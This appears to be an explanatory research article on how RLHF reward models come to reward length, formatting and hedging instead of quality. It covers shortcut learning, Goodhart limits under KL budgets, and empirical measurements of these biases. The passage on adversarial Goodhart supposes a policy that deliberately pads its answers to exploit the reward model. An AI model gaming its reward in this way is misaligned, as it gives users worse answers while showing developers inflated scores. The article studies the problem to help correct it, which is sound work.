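# Spurious features in reward models as shortcut learning, and what they imply for how far a policy can be optimized

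## What do a reward model, a KL budget and a Goodhart limit mean?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much a person would like the response. Developers train it on comparisons in which people chose between two responses, then use its scores to improve a language model, called the policy. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard step in making chat assistants. It depends on the scores tracking what people value. Scores often also track other features, such as length and formatting, and these matter more as developers optimize harder against the score.

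*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. The short one is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long one makes the same three points in 41 words and calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification." A language model made such pairs by lengthening the answers to 100 user questions and then shortening the results, so that both versions were rewrites. The longer version won the majority of human votes in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models scored it higher in 60.1% on average. Another pair answers a question about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. One answer describes specific models and training data, while the other has headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" with little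 under them. Most human judges preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

Reward models can be biased toward long answers or against them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either plain (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model performed at chance when the correct answer was plain and far better when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, showed the reverse bias and could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. In both cases length is a spurious feature, a property that predicts preference in the training data but does not make a response better.

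### From comparisons to a score

Each training example holds a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the annotator preferred and a response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

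P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training searches for the network r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))],

an average over all the pairs in the data. A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the preferred response leads by two points it contributes 0.13, and if it trails by two points it contributes 2.13.

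Nothing in this loss refers to the reason for a choice. In a sample of the data behind the four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses had a structured format, annotators had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. A network that could detect structure and nothing else would do best on those pairs by giving structured responses a bonus of 0.64 points, and its average loss there would fall from 0.693 to 0.644. That is a small gain, but it comes from a feature that is very easy to compute. (Networks tend to use simple features before complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias.)

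Comparison data fix the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. If one adds to every score a constant C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, it cancels in the difference and the loss does not change. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better. This is harmless when a method only compares responses to the same prompt, but it matters when researchers combine several reward models, since each may have different constants. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

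### Two ways to optimize, and how to measure the distance

Optimization starts from a reference policy, usually a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good responses. The usual measure of how far the optimized policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with responses y drawn from π.

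The distance is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose that one in twenty of the reference policy's answers is longer than 500 words. A policy that always writes such long answers, but otherwise writes them just as the reference policy would, is log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the reference policy. A distance of six nats corresponds to giving only a kind of answer that the reference policy gives about once in 400 times, and ten nats to a kind it gives about once in 22,000. A KL budget is the largest distance from the reference policy that a training run or a sampling method is allowed to reach.

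Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. Its standard objective sets the reward against the distance:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference policy, so a small β allows a large KL budget. The problem has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). The constant C(x) drops out here too. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small scoring error can have a large effect. Suppose a reward model scores long answers half a point too high and β is 0.1, a value inside the range that Eisenstein and colleagues used. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by e⁵, or about 148. In practice, training only approximates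 this solution, usually with the proximal policy optimization algorithm.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. This too defines a new policy, and its KL distance obeys a simple bound:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed, while for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to move far from the reference policy.

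Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often used as the exact distance, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the selected policy can at most return the better output every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one. Long free-form answers come much closer to that condition than yes-or-no answers do.

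### Proxy reward, gold reward and the peak

Checking whether optimization helps requires a second score that the policy does not optimize. Asking people at every step costs too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao et al. trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, and called the score from a smaller model the proxy reward. They then optimized a policy against the proxy reward, with reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

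The proxy and gold rewards both start at zero when plotted against KL distance, because Gao and colleagues centre them on the reference policy. The two rewards climb together at first. The gold reward then climbs more slowly, peaks and falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. They also fitted equations to these curves. The Goodhart limit is the KL distance at which the gold reward peaks. Overoptimization is the region past this limit, where the proxy reward rises as the gold reward falls.

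A Goodhart limit is specific to a combination of reward model and optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, and that its gold reward peaks at a larger KL distance. They warn against using KL to compare methods, because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The gold reward stands for quality in the experiment, so if the gold model gives higher scores to long answers, the experiment counts length as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

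### Four ways for a score to come apart from quality

The Goodhart limit is named after Goodhart's law, which is itself named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, and Gao and colleagues apply all four to reward models.

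Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward equals quality plus a term for length, and length is independent of quality in the reference policy's answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer then selects partly for quality and partly for length. If both terms are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in proxy reward times Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(length term)). With equal variances, quality is expected to rise by half as much as the proxy reward. Expected quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy reward but doesn't fall. This result depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a power-law tail heavier than the goal's, the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores.

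In extremal Goodhart, the relation between the proxy and the true objective holds within the range of the collected data and fails outside it. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher at lengths no annotator saw, where more words no longer help. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

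Causal Goodhart can occur without extreme values. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length and quality correlate through a common cause. A policy that learns to pad its answers makes them longer but no more informative, so the score rises without any gain in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal Goodhart by intervention, a change to the system itself, whereas the regressional and extremal kinds need only selection. By that criterion, reinforcement learning is more exposed to causal Goodhart than best-of-n, because it can teach a policy to pad, while best-of-n selects among answers that the reference policy already writes.

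Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals. For example, a policy might work out that the reward model favours length and deliberately pad its answers to get a high score for content that people would otherwise reject. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their models were too weak, and they caution that their results may not apply to models that can do it.

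They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the extremal kind. That is an inference from the shape of the curve, since regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot produce a peak. A toy calculation shows why the distinction matters for spurious features. Let the proxy reward be q + b·l, where q is the quality of the content, l is length relative to the usual length, and b is the reward model's reliance on length. In the reference policy, let q and l be independent and standard normal. Let the gold reward be q − c·l², so that unusual length costs something. Under the exact solution given above, average quality rises by 1/β and average length by b/β, at a KL distance of (1 + b²)/(2β²). The gold reward then peaks at

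KL = (1 + b²)/(8c²b⁴).

If length is harmless (c = 0), there is no peak, and the policy only wastes part of its KL budget on padding. With c = 0.2, the Goodhart limit is 6.25 nats when the reliance b is 1 and 62.5 nats when b is 0.5. Real reward models have many spurious features and are not linear in them, so this example illustrates that lower reliance raises the limit but does not predict the limit for any real model.

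If real reward models behave at all like this, anything that reduces reliance on spurious features should allow a larger KL budget. Larger reward models may rely less on length and style, or they may only detect them more precisely. Averaging several reward models might help with less compute, but only if their errors differ. Developers can measure reliance before optimization begins, so it would be useful to know what it predicts about gold reward at larger KL distances, where the policy writes responses unlike any in the training data.

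## Why would a reward model learn length and style before quality?

Length and formatting are easy to compute and often correlate with the answer that people chose, so a neural network tends to learn them early in training. Once a network can predict most of its training labels from these features, little error remains for it to learn anything harder. This explanation comes from work on image classifiers and small artificial tasks. It should partly apply to reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss is similar to the loss used to train classifiers, but preference data differ from those tasks in ways that can weaken the effect.

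### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In the paper's simplest example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with this layout but no better than chance on pictures without it, so it has learned location rather than shape. Nothing in the training data favours shape, since location, shape and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes.

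An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same distribution, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it. A shortcut passes that test and fails only when the distribution changes. High accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection therefore does not show whether a reward model scores quality or partly scores length. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) use this idea to define shortcuts in reward models. They divide the features of a response into spurious and generalizable ones. A reward model has learned a shortcut if its accuracy is much lower on pairs where the spurious features no longer go with the preferred response, even though the generalizable features are distributed as before.

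According to Geirhos and colleagues, collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes a shortcut, because many shortcuts come from natural relationships that a larger dataset also contains. Most cows stand on grass, so a classifier can identify cows by detecting grass. In another of their examples, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. The link between length and quality is also a natural relationship.

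### Simple features and complex ones

A network can learn a shortcut only if it is present in the data, but this does not explain why the network would learn it when a better feature is also present. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using datasets in which they could state exactly how simple each feature was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The simplest feature needs one piece, because all positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and all negative ones between −1 and −0.1. The complex features need four, because the two classes alternate across five slabs. One dataset had a single simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any of the 50 alone would have allowed perfect accuracy.

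To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomized them, replacing a feature's value in each test example with a random draw from its values across the dataset. This leaves the feature's distribution intact but breaks its link with the label. They then computed the AUC, a measure of how well the network's scores separate the classes, on which 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomizing the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5. Randomizing all the complex features at once left it at 1.0, and the scores had essentially the same distribution as before. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, which shows that they were able to learn the complex ones.

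An image version gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard architectures classified these pictures perfectly, and randomizing the photographs did not change their scores. One of the four, GoogLeNet, could still tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

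In both of these datasets, the simple feature was as good as the complex ones, so a network lost no accuracy by using it. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature until it could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature still predicted 100%. Six fully connected networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data, and fell to about 50% when the simple feature was randomized. They relied on the simple feature even though the complex ones would have made them about five points more accurate. This result is the most relevant to length, which predicts people's choices far less well than quality presumably does. Shah and colleagues demonstrated it only on their own datasets and conjecture that it holds more widely.

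Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined simplicity bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer and established that such networks have it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group of examples is more complex for the model than another.

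### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent changes a network in proportion to its remaining errors, which suggests a mechanism for simplicity bias. A feature that the network learns quickly removes most of the error on the examples that contain it, so those examples then contribute little to learning other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, when two features differ in strength and overlap in the examples they help to classify. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters,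 an approximation that holds for very wide networks.

Pezeshki and colleagues ran experiments that included handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set. A normally trained network classified only 23.7% of the test images correctly. Adding a penalty on large outputs raised accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. They had access to the test set when they chose the penalty's strength, so a developer who did not know the shortcut might gain less.

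The penalized network had still learned colour. On blank coloured images it was right only 9.4% of the time, the same as the normal network. It did better on coloured digits because it was less confident about colour and had also learned shape, which could then outweigh colour. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that learning the shortcut is not a problem in itself, and that the damage comes from failing to learn the other features. This is less reassuring for a reward model, because a policy can keep increasing length for as long as length adds to the score, whereas the strength of colour in a classifier's images is fixed.

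Starvation can also be useful. If new data have the same dominant feature as the training data, a network that never learns the weaker features is less likely to overfit.

### How predictive a feature is, and how available

"Simple" has meant several things so far, such as needing few cuts or being frequent. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that determine whether a network uses a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, so a feature with predictivity 0.9 gives the right answer 90% of the time. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. Hermann and colleagues raised availability by making a feature larger in the input, and lowered it by passing the feature through layers of nonlinear functions that the network would have to undo.

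When two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier will use both to some degree, so the use of a feature does not prove that a network is biased towards it. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the reliance of an optimal classifier for the same data. When two features were equally predictive, networks were biased towards the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, this happened even when the more available feature was less predictive. The bias grew with the depth of the network and was small in linear models. A theoretical analysis of two-layer networks also found an availability bias in networks with the common ReLU activation, but none in linear networks.

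In one experiment, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and availability was the area each shape covered. An image classifier relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. Text may work similarly. Headings and length are visible across a whole response, while a mistake that invalidates a proof may take up three words. Hermann and colleagues also found that the background in more natural images influenced a bird classifier more than the background's predictivity justified, and they saw the same pattern in networks already trained on a large image collection. This matters because reward models start from pretrained language models. Pretraining could make content features more available than they would be to an untrained network, but not necessarily as available as length.

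### The same mechanism in the Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry loss is the cross-entropy loss with a difference between two scores in place of a classifier's output. Suppose that a reward model's score is a weighted sum of length and quality. For a pair of responses, let Δ_length and Δ_quality be the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's, and let m be the resulting difference in score:

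m = w_length · Δ_length + w_quality · Δ_quality.

Gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss then changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − σ(m)) · Δ_feature.

The first factor, the residual, is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the choice people made, and it is the same for all features. *ENCORE* (2025) studies safety reward models that add up weighted scores for separate rules. It derives a gradient of this form and points out that a rule unrelated to people's choices gets almost no update. Spurious features get larger updates because they do predict choices.

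In one example pair, the preferred answer is 2 units longer and 0.5 units higher in quality than the other. The table gives the update to each weight at the start of training, when both weights are zero, and after the length weight has reached 1. The last row is for a different pair, in which the better answer is 2 units shorter.

| Pair | Length weight | Residual | Update to length weight | Update to quality weight |
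|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 0 | 0.50 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Longer answer wins | 1 | 0.12 | +0.24 | +0.06 |
| Shorter answer wins | 1 | 0.88 | −1.76 | +0.44 |

At the start, the length weight grows four times as fast as the quality weight, because the two answers differ four times as much in length. By the time the length weight reaches 1, the update to the quality weight has fallen from 0.25 to 0.06, even if the quality weight hasn't changed. In practice the quality weight would grow too, which reduces the update slightly further, to 0.05. At that point the model badly mispredicts pairs in which the shorter answer wins, so their residual is large, and one such pair changes the quality weight as much as seven in which the longer answer wins. It also lowers the length weight.

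The amount of starvation to expect therefore depends on how often the shorter answer wins. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 0.5 in quality in every pair and is the longer one in a share p of them. If the length weight settles before the quality weight has moved, the average update to quality is then p(1 − p). With p = 0.95 this is 0.05, a fifth of its initial value. With p = 0.655, the share that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structured responses, it is 0.23, only a tenth below its initial value. A single feature of that strength would hardly slow the learning of quality, but several surface features that together predict most choices could slow it a great deal.

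In this example the quality weight would eventually outgrow the length weight, because quality predicts the preferred answer in every pair and length does not. A real network may never get that far, because it can memorize the exceptions, which are the pairs in which the shorter answer wins. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with one feature that determined the label, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times larger, and 298 features of pure noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most examples and memorized the exceptions from their noise. If a reward model memorizes its exceptions from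 incidental details, their residuals shrink and it stops learning about quality from them.

This result is compatible with the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear models have little bias. The inputs in their experiment varied only with the two features, so their linear models had no noise to memorize.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of a Bradley-Terry update depends on the residual and on the distance between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. For the final layer, which turns the representation into a score, the size is exactly the product of the residual and the distance. For the rest of the network, that product is an upper limit under a smoothness assumption. Among pairs with nearly equal residuals, they found larger updates where the representations were further apart. On RewardBench, a standard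 set of test pairs for reward models, the distances and updates were smallest for reasoning problems, where a correct program and a faulty one may differ by a single line. Rescaling the loss to offset distance raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs by over 5%. This is what one would expect if reward models learn large visible differences at the expense of small decisive ones, although the distance reflects every difference between two responses, not just length.

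Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measured how much a pair's score difference changed when they neutralized surface features such as formatting and wordiness in the preferred response, and gave pairs with large changes less weight in training. Recomputing the measure throughout training raised accuracy on RM-Bench, another set of test pairs, from 69.0% to 73.1%. Computing it only once, before training, reduced accuracy to 66.4%. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that reliance on surface features emerges during training, so early measurements pick out the wrong pairs. That agrees with the gradient account, but neither study shows directly that a reward model learns length first and quality later.

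### Four sources of error

A reward model can overrate length for reasons other than simplicity bias. The usual remedies are more data, a larger network and averaging the scores of several reward models, and their effects depend on the cause. The table shows what each remedy could do in principle.

| Source of error | More pairs of the same kind | More capacity | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators prefer length | No effect | No effect | No effect |
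| Length correlates with quality in the data | No effect | Helps if the network judges quality better | No effect |
| The network favours simple features | Helps somewhat | Could go either way | Helps little |
| Finite-sample noise | Helps | Could make it worse | Helps in part |

Some annotators prefer longer or more structured answers, perhaps because these look more thorough. A reward model that reproduces their preference has learned its labels correctly, so this is not shortcut learning, even though the score departs from quality. More data would only make the estimate of that preference more precise. The earlier calculation gave structured responses a bonus of 0.64 points. The standard error would be about 0.21 with 100 pairs and about 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate would converge to 0.64, not zero.

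Length may also predict choices because better answers tend to be longer, even if annotators care only about quality. A network that judges quality imperfectly can then do better by using length as additional evidence. Suppose quality and length both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the network's judgement of quality has an error with variance 1. The best linear estimate of quality then gives length two thirds of the weight it gives the network's own judgement. If the variance of the error falls to 0.25, the ratio falls to one sixth. A more capable network could therefore rely less on length even with the same data. This reliance is a shortcut under the definition that Geirhos and colleagues use, since it fails once a policy makes answers longer without making them better, but it is not a bias under Hermann and colleagues' measure, because an optimal classifier would do the same.

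Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the correlation between length and quality, but adding pairs that vary the two independently would. The choice of responses can also matter when no Bradley-Terry score reproduces people's preferences exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting score then depends on which responses the annotators compared, so the score that fits best on the reference policy's responses may not fit best on an optimized policy's responses.

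Simplicity bias accounts for any reliance on length and style beyond what an optimal classifier would have. More data helps to the extent that it adds pairs in which the shorter answer wins and makes them harder to memorize, but it doesn't change their proportion. A larger pretrained network may represent quality in a form that is easier to use, but greater depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. Averaging several reward models should do little to reduce this reliance, since features that are simple for one network are usually simple for another.

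The remaining cause is finite-sample noise, which makes some features in a small dataset accompany the preferred response by chance. Geirhos and colleagues would class this as overfitting rather than a shortcut, and testing on held-out pairs reveals it. More data reduces it. Averaging several reward models removes the part that comes from random starting weights and the order of training examples, but models trained on the same pairs also share that sample's chance correlations. A larger network can memorize more of these correlations.

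### What the shortcut account predicts

If simplicity bias explains a substantial part of the errors of reward models, several things should follow.

- Reward models should favour length and formatting more than their annotators do, even between answers with the same content. If they favour them equally, the explanation lies in the labels.
- Accuracy should be high on held-out pairs from the training collection and much lower on pairs in which the better answer is the shorter or plainer one.
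- During optimization, length and formatting should increase early, and should keep increasing after quality has stopped improving.
- Larger reward models should rely less on surface features only if they have also become better at judging quality. More parameters alone should not be enough.
- Separately trained reward models should make errors in the same direction, so that averaging leaves much of the error in place.
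- Removing one shortcut should increase reliance on the next most available one. In a case that Geirhos and colleagues describe, a hiring tool at Amazon favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help, because it could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.
- Reward models with greater reliance on surface features before optimization should have lower Goodhart limits, as long as the measurement covers the features that optimization goes on to amplify.

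## How much do current reward models rely on length and style, and is it a shortcut?

Reinforcement learning against early reward models raised the score largely by making answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured this effect on three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat responses, labelled without human judges. A language model wrote one response in each pair under a prompt for helpful output and the other under a prompt for unhelpful output, and the first is labelled as better.

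After optimization, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other changes, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token bins and averaged the gain in reward within each bin. This gain at equal length made up 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a WebGPT run with three times the KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, the share was 15%. On Stack, answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy could gain less by lengthening them.

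Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the length-only policy's answers to the reference policy's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the real reward models scored 58%, 58% and 63%. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain these results, because choosing the longest of eight reference answers on WebGPT gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so a policy that has to write more learns to write more descriptively.

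These reward models' scores followed length much more closely than the labels did. The table compares them with reward models trained on balanced data, which Singhal and colleagues made by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlations are between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
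| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

A high correlation doesn't show that a reward model gives length too much weight, since a model that had learned only a tiny bonus for length would have a correlation of 1. The results on balanced data are more informative. If length had merely kept the WebGPT model from learning other features, balancing should have helped it learn them, but its accuracy fell almost to chance. Balancing discards data, though correcting an 11-point imbalance removes only a little over a tenth of the pairs. This model seems to have used length because it could learn little else from the labels. The Stack model still reached 61.9% accuracy without favouring length, so it had learned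 other features. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, probably because something that accompanies length, such as helpful detail, also predicts the label.

Singhal and colleagues also recorded the difference between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers during training. For most pairs, this difference stayed close to zero. The model's confident predictions nearly always favored the longer answer, including in most cases where they were wrong.

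### Five more recent reward models

Fein and colleagues tested whether this had changed by 2026. They gave five reward models pairs of correct and wrong answers to mathematics problems, with the correct answer either plain or padded. The oldest model, which OpenAssistant released in 2023 and built on the DeBERTa network, chose the correct answer in 49.5% of pairs when it was plain and 83.7% when it was padded. The wrong answers were about as long as the plain correct ones, so the higher figure reflects length, not mathematical ability. The other four models, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the correct answer in 75% to 85% of pairs when it was plain, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when it was padded.

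Hedging had a larger effect in most of these models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers to questions from four benchmarks, the models' accuracy in scoring them above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without one, because it misleads less. On one set of mathematics questions, a Skywork model gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score in only 0.7% of pairs. But the bias varies with the subject. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, the Allen Institute model favoured hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time.

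How strongly these models appear to rely on length depends on how it is measured. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of several hundred instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value across all responses, but only 0.10 among responses to the same instruction. The pooled figure also includes irrelevant differences between prompts, such as the constant C(x). The within-prompt figure is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, although they used other prompts and policies.

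Even a correlation within prompts can miss a bias. On ordinary sampled answers to mathematics questions, the four newer models had correlations between −0.02 and 0.03, yet they gave lower scores to correct answers that had been padded. They may penalize length only beyond the usual range, or they may penalize the style of padded text. Either way, a developer who tested the models only on the reference policy's ordinary answers would have missed the bias.

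### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference models favor formatting by removing one pattern, such as bold text, from responses that contained it. This gave 200 pairs of otherwise identical responses for each pattern. Five of six open preference models scored the bold version higher in 77.5% to 99% of pairs. The share of pairs in which the formatted version scored higher ranged from 50% to 93.5% for lists and from 15% to 97% for emojis.

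The model with the 15% result for emojis, FsfairX, had learned from 700,000 pairs in which emojis were slightly rarer in preferred responses (0.49%) than in rejected ones (0.61%). Bold text was slightly more common in preferred responses (2.40% against 1.74%), and FsfairX scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs. Small imbalances in the data became nearly uniform preferences, but this does not mean that FsfairX gave bold text too much weight. If bold text occurs independently in the two responses, these frequencies imply that the bold response wins about 58% of the training pairs in which only one has it, which makes the best-fitting bonus 0.33 points. That bonus, like any positive bonus, would win every comparison between otherwise identical responses. A win rate on such pairs therefore shows that a reward model is sensitive to a feature, but not how much quality the feature can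 outweigh.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately introduced a bias. They removed every example with lists or bold text from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, then added pairs in which only the preferred response had lists or bold text. The table gives the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on each mixture.

| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Win rate of lists | Win rate of bold text |
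|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, was enough to create a clear preference for lists. Policies optimized against reward models with these biases used more lists and bold text. The experiment is strong evidence that formatting is highly available in Hermann and colleagues' sense, because the network learned it from very few examples in a single pass through the data. It is weaker evidence of simplicity bias. The pattern was the only difference within each added pair, and no other pair contradicted it, so an optimal classifier would have learned the same preference.

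### Can one direction remove a bias?

A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, its activations, from which a last layer computes the score. Fein and colleagues tested whether a bias corresponds to a single direction among these activations. To find the direction for length, they averaged the activations for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for plain ones and scaled the result to a vector p of length 1. They then removed this direction from the activations h of any new response:

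h′ = h − (p · h)p.

If the last layer is linear, with score w · h, the corrected score is

w · h′ = w · h − (w · p)(p · h).

The correction subtracts a fixed multiple of the model's estimate of how "padded" the response is. It can remove a bias that is added to the score as a separate term, like b·l in the earlier toy example, but not a bias whose size or sign depends on the rest of the response.

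The table gives the results for length and hedging in percentage points. The length gap is accuracy when the correct answer is padded minus accuracy when it is plain, so an unbiased model would have a gap of zero. The hedging penalty is the fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Length gap before | Length gap after | Hedging penalty before | Hedging penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
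| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

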